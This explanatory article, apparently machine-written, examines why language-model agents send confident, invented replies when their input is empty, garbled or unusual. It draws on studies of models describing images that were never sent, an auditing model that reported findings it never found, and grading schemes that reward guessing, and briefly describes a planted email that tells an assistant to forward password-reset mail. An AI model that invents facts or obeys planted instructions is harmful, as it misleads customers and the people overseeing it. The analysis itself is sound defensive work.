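# How language-model agents fail on malformed or unusual input, and what changes when their replies are sent automatically

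## From a bad input to a sent message: the parts of the process

A language-model agent is a large language model that other software runs in a loop so that it can call tools and take actions. Large language models are the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a company's support department, an agent might look up an order, check a delivery date and write to the customer. Some agents only draft replies for a person to approve. With automatic sending, the reply goes to the recipient without that approval.

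In *Agentic Email*, the software author Martin Fowler (2026) describes people who give an agent access to their whole mailbox and let it draft some replies for approval and send others on its own. Companies also use agents to answer customer mail. The software company Intercom says that Fin, the support agent it sells, "replies instantly from your domain" and is used by more than 12,000 companies, though not all of them necessarily use it for email.

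Some messages reach the agent incomplete or garbled, for example because a customer forgot an attachment or a scanner garbled a page. An ordinary program often halts with an error on such input, but an agent often writes a fluent reply containing details that have no source in the customer's message. If replies are sent automatically, the customer receives that reply.

### How a language model produces text

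A language model works on tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or stretches of blank space (Sebastian Raschka, *Next-token prediction*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

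Raschka's *Autoregressive text generation* follows one such step with the prompt "Every effort moves you". If the chosen token is a comma, the software appends it, and the next round starts from the longer text. Each round adds exactly one token. Generation ends when the model emits an end-of-text token, the output reaches a length limit, or a stopping rule in the application takes effect.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over enormous quantities of text, compare each guess with the word that follows, and adjust the model to make that word more likely. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of "lamb" after "Mary had a little". Further training makes the model follow instructions, which a pure next-word predictor does not do reliably.

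That later training changes the probabilities but not the procedure. Generation has no separate step that checks the input and rejects it if it is unfit. A remark that a file is empty has to be generated as tokens, like the rest of the reply. The model may well produce that remark, but the procedure does not guarantee it.

A model writes a reply using only what it learned in training and what is in its context. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, defines context as "the set of tokens included when sampling". An agent's context includes the company's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, any data the tools have fetched, and the messages so far, including the model's own earlier output. The context has a maximum length. When a conversation gets close to it, the software can replace the conversation with a summary and continue from there, which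 Anthropic calls compaction. A careless summary can drop a detail that matters later.

### The agent loop

A model on its own only produces text. Surrounding software makes it an agent, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is a piece of ordinary code, such as a database query.

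Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains the mechanism. The developer supplies a list of tools and specifies what inputs each one takes. To call a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The application's code runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model then runs again on the longer context. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for another reason, such as hitting a length limit.

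OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same round trip for OpenAI models, and its examples include a function named "send_email". A model can write an email but needs such a function to send it.

### One email with an empty order file

In a hypothetical example, an office furniture company has an agent answering its support email. A customer, Dana Reyes, writes that she is attaching her firm's order and asks the company to confirm the quantities and tell her when the furniture will arrive. The attachment is correctly named "order.csv" and should contain a plain-text table, but it is zero bytes long because her spreadsheet program crashed during the export.

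The email arrives normally because a message with an empty attachment is still valid. The software then assembles the context from the company's instructions (be courteous, confirm the order details, give a delivery date), the tool descriptions, and Reyes's email with the attachment's name.

The model then outputs a tool call to read "order.csv". The application's code opens the file and returns its contents, an empty string.

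Many ordinary programs would have stopped here. A programmer might have imported the orders with pandas, a Python library for working with tables. Its function for reading such files raises an exception if the file is empty, with the message "No columns to parse from file". Unless somebody has written code to handle the exception, the program halts and an employee finds out that the order never came through. In *Fail Fast*, the programmer Jim Shore recommends that software fail immediately and visibly when an error occurs.

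Ordinary software does not always report a missing value. Shore describes a program that looks up the maximum number of connections in a configuration file. One version throws an exception if the setting is missing. The other silently uses 10, so that after a typing error in the file "everything will seem fine" until customers run into slowdowns that nobody can explain. The furniture company's agent resembles the second version but is harder to repair. No programmer chose what it puts in place of the missing order, so the substitute can't be found in the code as the 10 can, and it may be different next time.

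The interface between the application and the model does not supply the missing check either. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the content of a tool result is optional, so an empty result, such as one from an empty order file, is valid. The application can flag a result as an error, but the flag is also optional, and the developer has to write the code that sets it. The interface does enforce rules about format. If the application puts text before the tool result instead of after it, the request fails with a 400 error, the standard web code for a bad request. OpenAI leaves the format of a tool's output to the developer and adds that the model "will interpret that string as needed".

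The model could have responded to an explicit error message. In Anthropic's example, a weather service is down, so the application returns the error text with the flag set, and the model turns it into an apology to the user. A tool failure reported this way is a loud fault, whereas a quiet fault returns a well-formed but wrong value and no message. The result for "order.csv" is strictly neither, because the tool worked and returned exactly what the file contained.

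The model now produces the reply. Its context holds a polite request for quantities and a date, an instruction to confirm both, and a blank where the order should be. One possible reply is a note that Reyes's file arrived empty, with a request to send it again. Another is a thank-you for her order of 24 chairs and 6 desks, with a promise of delivery next Thursday. Suppose the model produces the second. It reads like any other order confirmation, but none of its numbers came from Reyes.

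The last tool call sends the message. The model outputs a request for the email tool with two arguments, an address and a body. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes such requests conform to the developer's specification. It would ensure that both fields are present and contain text, but not that a quantity in the body is real. The application runs the tool, the mail server accepts the message, and the loop ends.

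A person could have checked the message between the last two steps. Fowler describes a set-up in which the agent can read mail but has no internet connection, and writes its drafts to a text file for human review. This is meant to keep attackers from getting information out, but it would also have held the confirmation to Reyes for review. The reviewer would still have had to open the attachment to see that anything was wrong.

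### Malformed, unusual and planted input

Malformed input is input that is broken as data. Examples include the empty order file, a contract that breaks off mid-page because the upload stopped, and a scanned invoice that text-recognition software has turned into stray symbols.

Unusual input arrives intact, but it is unlike what the developers trained, instructed or tested the agent to handle. The furniture company might get a letter from the executor of a dead customer's will, who wants to cancel half an order and have the rest delivered to a law office. A supplier might send an invoice to the customer support address. A primary school might write its order as a poem.

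Programmers have long had methods for catching the first kind. *CWE-20*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the American non-profit MITRE, covers programs that fail to validate their input. The properties it lists for checking include size, syntax, data type, consistency between parts, and conformity to business rules. A size check alone would have caught "order.csv". Checking business rules can also catch some unusual input. In MITRE's example, "boat" is a valid string of letters but wrong in a field that expects a colour.

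MITRE advises developers to define acceptable input and to reject or convert everything else. The furniture company can do that for order files but hardly for letters from customers, and handling letters that fit no form is much of the reason for having an agent. A line of ordinary code can therefore deal with the empty attachment, but the executor's letter needs something closer to judgement.

Text that an attacker has planted is a separate problem, because its author wants a particular result. Fowler reproduces Willison's example of a friendly message to someone's email assistant, which claims that the owner wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from the inbox. NIST, the American standards institute, has published guidelines on attacks of this general kind, which it calls adversarial machine learning.

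Accidental bad input has no attacker behind it, and this affects which defences work. A check that catches empty files will keep catching them, because no one is rewriting them to get past it, as an attacker might after a failed attempt. But a filter that searches incoming mail for hidden instructions will miss an empty file, which contains none. Accidents also happen in the normal course of business, even when no one is targeting the company.

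### The confident wrong reply

The email to Reyes is a confident wrong reply, meaning one that is false or unfounded and shows no sign of doubt that a reader could notice. "Unfounded" includes lucky guesses. If her firm really had ordered 24 chairs and 6 desks, the email would have confirmed the correct quantities without any basis in what the company received.

Such a reply is hard for the sender to spot. Suppose the furniture company's monitoring counts errors, measures response times and records whether each message was sent. No program raised an exception, no tool result carried an error flag, the model stopped with the signal for a normal finish, and the mail server accepted the message. A correct confirmation would have left the same record. Somebody would have to compare the quantities in the email with those in the file to find the mistake, and the agent loop does not include that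 step. Fin's vendor promises that cases the agent cannot resolve go to a human employee, but this helps only if the system detects a problem, and to the company this case looks like an answered question.

Reyes has different evidence, and in some ways less. She cannot see the empty tool result, and the reply comes from the address she wrote to. Intercom's *Set Fin AI Agent live for email* tells companies to authenticate their domain so that they can send messages from their usual support address, partly because this gives customers "confidence that your emails are coming from you". She might catch the wrong quantities, since she has her own copy of the order, but she cannot check the delivery date, which she asked for because she did not know it. People tend to write to a support desk about things they cannot look up themselves, so they often struggle to notice when that part of the answer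 is wrong.

Accidental bad input therefore raises three questions. Why does a model complete an order confirmation in the same tone as usual when it has no order to confirm? How can testers find such replies before customers do if the logs look normal? And what does automatic sending add to the harm, when nobody reads the reply before it is sent and the same fault can affect many customers?

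## Replies about input that is missing, empty or unreadable

The model that confirmed Dana Reyes's order had not received one, but almost everything else in its context suggested that one was attached. People who write "please confirm the attached order" have usually attached an order, and the replies usually discuss it. A model trained on such text tends to assign high probability to a reply that includes quantities, even when its input contains none.

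The same thing can happen with images, and researchers have measured how often. Many current models accept pictures as well as text, and an attached picture is added to the context with the question. If the upload fails, the model receives only the question. That is still a valid request, since people often ask models questions without pictures. But "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies that there is an X-ray showing a fracture, so a model that answers directly will name a type of fracture without having seen an X-ray.

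### Questions about images that nobody attached

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Phantom-0, a test of 200 questions about images that are never supplied. The Stanford University group wrote ten questions for each of 20 categories, which range from brain scans and skin lesions to birds, circuit diagrams and handwritten notes. They sent each question with no image, no standing instructions and no hint that anything was missing. If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added the sentence "Answer based on the image."

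The researchers then had GPT-5 judge whether each response mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. They counted every response that did neither as a mirage, their word for a confident description of an image that does not exist. The models they tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the average mirage rate was over 60%.

The answers are very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a licence plate as "BYR 3342" from Texas, and estimated a crowd at exactly ninety-eight people. GPT-5 wrote up a chest X-ray in the standard format of a radiology report and reported nothing wrong, which could be as dangerous as a false alarm if the real X-ray showed a tumour. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, so at least one of them would have been wrong about any real slide. Each described the textbook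 features of the tissue it named.

This scoring can err in both directions. It doesn't count a response as a mirage if it invents a fracture but hedges about it, yet it does count a vague response that describes nothing and doesn't mention that the input is missing. GPT-5 also judged its own answers along with those of the other models. Each category has only ten questions, so one answer changes a model's rate in that category by ten percentage points. The overall average is therefore more reliable than any comparison between categories, such as birds and X-rays.

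Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations, in which a model adds false details to a real task, such as an invented reference in an essay. In a mirage, the model invents the input itself and bases the rest of the conversation on it. The furniture company's agent did this when it confirmed an order it had no evidence of. If it had misread 24 chairs as 42 in a real file, that would have been an ordinary error about an order.

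### Instructions that make it worse

The researchers repeated the test with a standing instruction, of a kind testers commonly use, to "base your statements on the visual evidence in the data". With no image, the instruction raised the mirage rate of nearly every model, and most reached 90% to 100%. Earlier work had found that such prompts improve accuracy when an image is present.

One plausible explanation is that the instruction implies there is visual evidence, which makes the model more likely to describe some. The furniture company's instruction to confirm the order details may well work the same way. Its author was thinking of emails with an order attached, and it gives the model no alternative for emails without one.

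Stating the number of attachments had a similar effect. Asadi and colleagues found that models pointed out the missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the developers' programming interface, and they suspect that the apps contain extra safeguards. But when they put a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" before the question, mirages became about as common in the apps as through the interface. The line also sharply raised the rates through the interface.

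This matters for email agents because developers build them on the programming interface and mail software often lists a message's attachments. The line was false in the experiment, but it would have been true in Reyes's case, since her email had one attachment, which was empty. If a developer passes on the number of files but not their sizes, the model's input suggests that there is content and includes nothing to show that it is missing.

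All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Their rates won't necessarily be lower, because in the study the newest version of a model sometimes had a higher average rate than its predecessors.

Asadi and colleagues warn that an image can fail to upload or get lost between two steps of an agent's work, and that the model may then describe an image it never received. An agent that stops replying altogether is easier to deal with. Instinct is an assistant that manages inboxes and makes bookings for people who text or call it. According to NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* (2026), a configuration problem kept it from answering WhatsApp users for part of the morning on 2 November 2026. Its founder, Noah Shinn, wrote that the company had received their messages and was following up with anyone who had not got a response. The company could tell whom to contact by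 looking for unanswered messages, which would not have worked if Instinct had replied with invented details.

### Scans that nobody sent, with diseases nobody has

Mirages might matter less if the invented content were harmless, so Asadi and colleagues examined what a model describes when a medical image is missing. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and give a final diagnosis for five kinds of absent image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request 200 times, changing only the seed, the number that determines the random draws of tokens.

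The most frequent single results included "normal" and responses with no diagnosis, such as refusals or remarks that the image was missing. But diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were among the most common diagnoses.

The prompt in this test falsely stated that one image was attached, so the results cannot show how often Gemini 3 Pro would invent a diagnosis without that statement. The request for a "final diagnosis" may also have steered the model towards diagnosing disease. Still, a patient whose upload fails might well type something similar, and an app might well add the attachment count to the prompt.

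People rarely ask for a diagnosis of a mole that doesn't worry them, and medical textbooks and case reports mostly show diseased tissue. If models learn from such material, they may invent disease because that is what tends to follow a request for a diagnosis. The study did not test this explanation. If it is right, it would also apply outside medicine, where an invented order or complaint would be believable because it resembled the ones people most often write about.

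### Right answers without evidence

A mirage can still be correct. Asadi and colleagues removed the pictures from six widely used tests of image and video understanding and asked the questions unchanged. Four models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the pictures. For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images without seeing the images (about 44%), compared with 61.5% when it had them.

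Chance accounts for some of this. Random guessing would get about 20% right on the microscopy test, which has five options per question, and half right on one of the other tests, which consists of yes-or-no questions. The rest has to come from the text. The wording of a question can help narrow down the answer. For example, a question about treatment for a smoker with a cough already limits what the X-ray is likely to show. Some models may also have been trained on the published test questions.

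The researchers also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen, it beat all the large models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, even though it could not process the X-rays.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that models learn to rely on text in this way during training, when a model receives an image and a question and developers adjust it towards the right answer. If the question alone is enough to predict the answer, training does not force the model to use the image. The researchers did not examine the models' inner workings, and they present this explanation as an inference for others to test.

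If most of the furniture company's customers order chairs by the dozen, an agent that invents "24 chairs" will sometimes be right. When the company sends replies automatically, these lucky guesses mean that fewer customers get a wrong confirmation. But an employee who checks a sample of sent emails against the final orders will underestimate how often the agent writes without having read anything. The company will notice the invented orders mostly when a customer orders something unusual.

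An employee also can't reliably tell that a file was blank by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In the examples Asadi and colleagues looked at, this reasoning described visual features of the absent image and looked no different from reasoning written with a real one.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

GPT-5.1 also took three of the tests with instructions that stated "the image has been removed for this question" and told it to make its best guess and give its reason. It scored lower on all three than it had without this notice. On one of them, which covers 30 academic subjects, its score fell in 23 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

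Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model does worse when told that the image is missing because the warning makes it reason cautiously from the obvious clues in the question. Without the warning, it proceeds as if the image were there, and in doing so picks up hidden patterns in the test that cautious reasoning misses.

The experiment fits that account but can't establish it. It covered only one model, and the added sentences combined a notice that the image was missing, an instruction to guess and a request for a reason. Any of these could have lowered the score. Testing them one at a time would give better evidence of the cause.

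In this experiment, the image was missing in both versions, but GPT-5.1 answered differently when the text said so. A developer could use this by having ordinary code detect an empty file and write "order.csv is empty" into the context. The experiment could not show whether the model would then ask for the file again, because the model had instructions to guess.

### An audit of documents that may never have arrived

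All of this evidence concerns images and video. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study that grew out of coursework at the University of North Texas, tested text documents. The researchers planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers on supply chains and medicine and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them: a misspelling such as "efficency", a reversed claim (for example, "robust" changed to "fragile"), and an absurd phrase (in many papers, "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain").

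The model worked through 60 of these papers in three rounds, with the following results.

| Round | Papers | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Small batches (7 and 3 papers) | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Large batches (six of 8 papers) | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the last round Gemini reported no trouble and returned tables in exactly the requested format, with page numbers, the supposed original wording and a reason for each finding. The tables listed phrases such as "telepathic squirrel", "quantum-powered toaster" and "pogo stick equation", which closely resemble the absurd phrases the researchers had actually planted but appear in none of the papers. Gemini had produced the kind of finding that such an audit should contain, just as it had produced a plausible licence plate for Asadi and colleagues.

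Someone who received only the tables could not have told the invented findings from the real ones. Each finding claims that a particular phrase appears in a particular paper, so a text search would have exposed the invented ones immediately. An invented delivery date is harder to catch because there may be no document to search.

The paper's figures cast doubt on its title, which attributes the failure to batch size. In the second round, the batch of seven papers was the better of the two, with 15 of 21 errors found. In the third round, each of the six batches had eight papers, and four yielded nothing. One extra paper per batch is unlikely to explain that drop, but the growing context might if all six batches shared one conversation.

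Another possible explanation is that the model never received the papers in the third round, which would make the case similar to Reyes's empty file. Parekh and colleagues gave the model web links and asked it to fetch the papers itself, and the fetching may have failed. They acknowledge that they cannot separate this from overload, and they recommend a test that holds the batch size fixed and changes only how the text reaches the model. The model reported "disco dance" where the planted phrase was "volcano dance", which suggests that at least some text got through, but this is a single near miss. The study as a whole rests on one run of one model.

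The first two rounds are informative about garbled input because the model had evidently read at least some of the papers in those rounds. It found nine of 12 absurd phrases but only six of 12 misspellings and six of 12 reversed claims. These numbers are too small to rank the three kinds of error, but they suggest that a company cannot count on a model to notice damage in a document, even when finding damage is its only task. An agent that answers customers is not told to look for such damage, for example a 3 that a scanner has turned into an 8.

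### An apple in a chest X-ray

A model can also mistake an intact image for something else. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the medical software company Harrison.ai on its own radiology model, which drafts reports on X-rays. The testers used an image generator to produce a realistic-looking X-ray of an apple inside a human chest. The radiology model accepted it as a genuine X-ray and reported a breast prosthesis on the left side. When the testers challenged the finding, the model repeated it.

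Here the model did use the image. A map of the regions that most influenced its answer highlighted the apple. An apple-shaped shadow looks somewhat like an implant, and implants, unlike apples, appear in real chest X-rays. The developers therefore call the mistake reasonable, and it is in the sense that the prosthesis was the closest match among the things the model had learned. But a doctor who relied on the report would still have a record of an implant that the patient does not have.

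The furniture company's agent could make the same kind of mistake with the letter from a dead customer's executor. If it treated the letter as an ordinary cancellation, the closest familiar request, it would address its reply to the dead customer and might ignore the law office.

Harrison.ai's system also gives each answer a confidence score, calculated from signals inside the model rather than from the model's wording. In the report's examples, ordinary X-rays scored slightly above 0.8. The score dropped to 0.76 for one of Wilhelm Röntgen's first X-rays, a blurry image of a hand from the 1890s, although the model answered correctly. It stayed high for the apple, even though the model's answer was wrong, and that image looked normal.

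These are single examples chosen by the model's developer, and Mall and colleagues stress that they have not yet calibrated the score, that is, matched it to how often the model is right. They still conclude that unfamiliar images should be screened out, and their own system is meant to detect and reject such images before it reports anything. That helps only if the filter detects that the image is unusual, and the model had already treated the apple as a real X-ray.

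## Why the wrong reply sounds certain

The invented confirmation to Dana Reyes has correct spelling, a polite greeting and the usual layout, but its facts are wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this kind of gap between form and facts to what a model can learn from text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that are common in the training text, so models rarely get them wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never come across a person's birthday can't work it out from other people's. It has still learned that a date comes after "was born on", so it writes one.

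For an idealised version of this problem, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves a lower limit on how often a model gets facts such as birthdays wrong. After next-word training, its error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should invent an answer for at least about 20% of all birthdays, even if the training text contains no mistakes. The proof uses the facts seen once to estimate how many the model has never seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

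Reyes's order is an extreme case, because it appears neither in the training text nor in the context.

The proof covers only the first stage of training. Developers then train models further, partly to reduce made-up answers, and "I don't know" is an easy phrase to learn. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still make up answers because of how developers grade the models.

### Why guessing pays

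Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score and even a 1-in-365 chance raises it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The grading also favours precise guesses, since "September 30" can earn the point and "sometime in autumn" probably can't.

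Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth uses a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower under its instructions than a fair answer that contains an invention. Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for requesting clarification, so a reply asking Reyes to send her file again would score zero, the same as the invented order.

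*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declines far more often and makes many fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

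In a test of a simple remedy, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice, compared the two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. The models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer choosing between versions by accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

The experiment can't show that any developer has made that choice. GPT-5-mini is some evidence against a strong version of the argument, because OpenAI released it even though its caution slightly lowered its accuracy. OpenAI also rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable in its summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, because a model can abstain when uncertain. The grading explains why abstention is hard to train, but developers can still train for it if they are willing to accept a lower score.

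A business can create the same incentive as an academic test. If the furniture company judged its agent by the share of emails the agent answered without human help, the confirmation to Reyes would count as a success and a request for a new file might not.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. They choose a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected score is

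p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering beats abstaining if its expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p). The pt terms cancel, which leaves p > t. So answering is better only if the chance of being right, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2, which the 2026 version corrects.) The expected scores are then as follows.

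| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong grading | Errors cost 3 points | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

If customers' orders are very similar, an invented order might have a 10% chance of being right. Ordinary grading would still reward the guess, but with the penalty for wrong answers, guessing would lose points on average.

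Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and several school and university entrance exams have done it. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the grading rule, because the right confidence threshold for answering depends on the situation. In their example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. If the penalty is unstated, either a model that guesses often or one that guesses rarely could score higher, depending on the size of a penalty that neither was given. Once the SimpleQA questions included the grading rule, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

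The furniture company could write a similar rule into its agent's instructions. But the rule compares the chance of being right with the threshold, so it only works if the model has a usable estimate of that chance.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such an estimate inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They studied "features", which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a sport or a person. They traced how features strengthen or suppress one another, then checked the result by turning features up or down in the model itself.

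In one case, researchers asked the model which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. When they had it continue a sentence about him, it wrote that he plays pickleball. In the usual chat format, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

The difference came from a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer". The chat format seems to switch these on whatever the question, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed them, and the model answered "Basketball". Turning up the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made the model name seemingly random sports, including chess. Turning them down in the question about Jordan sometimes made it answer with words such as "Underspecified".

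This arrangement can produce wrong answers. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the features for known names and answers were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team whose name it did not recognise.

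The model recognized Karpathy's name, and this was apparently enough to suppress "can't answer" even though the model could not correctly name one of his papers. It then produced a plausible title in his field. In this account, weak familiarity can lead the model to answer, and the answer reads just like one it has good grounds for.

The furniture company might see the same thing if a customer asked for the part number of a castor on a famous office chair. The chair's name is common in the training text, but the part number may not be. Reyes's email is a less certain match. Her request looks familiar, but Lindsey and colleagues tested familiar names, and their work doesn't show whether a familiar kind of request has the same effect. The "can't answer" features are still relevant because they are also active when an assistant questions the premise of a request, as it would have to do to point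 out that a file is empty.

The evidence is too limited to generalise much further. The researchers studied one model, now two years old, found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose to present the successes. Their tracing method uses a simplified copy of the model, so they checked the results in the original, and some of those checks failed. For instance, turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Many interventions also had to be much stronger than the naturally occurring activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. An earlier study by Ferrando and colleagues, which they cite, also found features for known and unknown names that affected whether a model answered, which makes the general idea more credible than the details of the circuit.

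### Abnormal strings

Some malformed input causes trouble at the level of tokens, the units of text a model reads. Developers usually build a model's fixed vocabulary of tokens by collecting frequent strings from a body of text, but they may then train the model on different text. If a string is common in the first and nearly absent from the second, it becomes a glitch token, one the model has almost no chance to learn how to handle. When a glitch token appears in the input, the model may treat it as a different word or write something unrelated. In a well-known case from 2023, models in the GPT-3 family could not repeat a Reddit member's username.

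An email agent is most likely to encounter such a string in machine-generated text that a customer has pasted into a message, like a log file or web code. A string that causes errors in one model may be harmless in another because models have different vocabularies.

A long run of one ordinary token causes a different problem. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces it to "attention sinks". Attention is how a model draws on information from earlier positions at each point in the text, giving some positions more weight than others. Models tend to put a lot of weight on the first token, which is called an attention sink, even if it contains no useful information. Researchers think this helps models write fluently because it puts spare attention where it does no harm.

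To do this, a model has to detect which token is first. Yona and colleagues worked out how LLaMA-2, a model that Meta released in 2023, manages it:

1. Parts of the first attention layer look mainly for tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself, and this marks it as first.
2. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to the mark by making the token's internal representation very large.
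3. Later layers give this large representation a high weight.

In a long run of the same word, each late copy is preceded almost entirely by identical copies, so the text before the run has less influence as the run grows. Yona and colleagues prove that the last copy's representation gets ever closer to that of the same token standing alone. The first layer then marks the copies as if each were the start of a text, the neurons enlarge them, and later layers give them weight that should have gone to other tokens. As a result, the output drifts away from the repeated word. In one example, the older LLaMA-1 went from a run of "poem" to well-formed sentences about the industrialisation of the United States in the nineteenth century, which it then repeated.

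The explanation has good causal support. Switching off the neurons shrank the enlarged representations of both the first token and the repeated ones. Holding one neuron at its normal value stopped the failure in the researchers' examples and changed three models' scores on five standard tests by less than two percentage points.

However, the experiments used small open models from several years ago. The effect took hundreds or thousands of repetitions, depending on the model, and some words did not produce it. Only LLaMA-2 showed the exact first-layer behaviour. The furniture company would see something like this only if an export were badly broken, such as a table with the same cell copied a thousand times. Its developers could use ordinary code to shorten such runs, but this would miss some mixtures of different tokens that have the same effect.

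A customer who asked about desks and got a paragraph on American industry would at least see that something had gone wrong. Such failures show that a model can keep writing good sentences when its processing of the input has broken down, but they are often less deceptive than a reply that invents an order.

### What calibration means

A wrong reply would be easier to catch if it came with a reliable confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often answers with that score are correct, so about 80% of answers with a score of 80% are correct.

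Suppose the furniture company's agent gives a confidence score to each of 100 draft replies. It scores 60 of them at 95%, but only 45 of those (75%) are right, so it is overconfident about them by 20 percentage points. It scores the other 40 at 60%, and 24 of those (60%) are right, so there is no gap. The average gap, weighted by the number of replies, is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 percentage points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

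A score can have a low calibration error and still not help the company decide which drafts to hold back. In this example 69 of the 100 replies are right, so an agent that gave every reply a score of 69% would have no calibration error, but its scores wouldn't distinguish right replies from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that carries no information about whether an answer is right has a discrimination of 50%.

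The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, which is called its stated confidence. Developers can also calculate a score from the probabilities of the tokens, or train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict errors from the model's internal activity. In long replies, a low token probability may only mean that the same fact could be phrased in many ways.

Next-word training tends to produce calibrated probabilities. Kalai and colleagues explain that if a model's probabilities were consistently too high or too low, rescaling them would improve its predictions, so training removes the error. Later training can undo this calibration. They reprint OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after next-word training and less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs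 they want.

### Confidence on unfamiliar input

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested recent agents from six companies on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, running each question three times. The folder held only the documents with the answer in the "clean" version, and many irrelevant ones as well in the "buried" version. The agents had to state their confidence from 0 to 100. The results below are for answers with a stated confidence of at least 90, from the two agents that Sánchez compares most closely.

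| Agent | Folder | Answers | Average stated confidence | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Clean | 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Buried | 118 | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Clean | 97 | 94.5 | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Buried | 81 | 93.5 | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer in the clean version a score of 90 or more, so its scores did not help tell right answers from wrong ones. For scores in the same range, Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated when the folder was clean and slightly overconfident when it wasn't. Current models are therefore not always overconfident.

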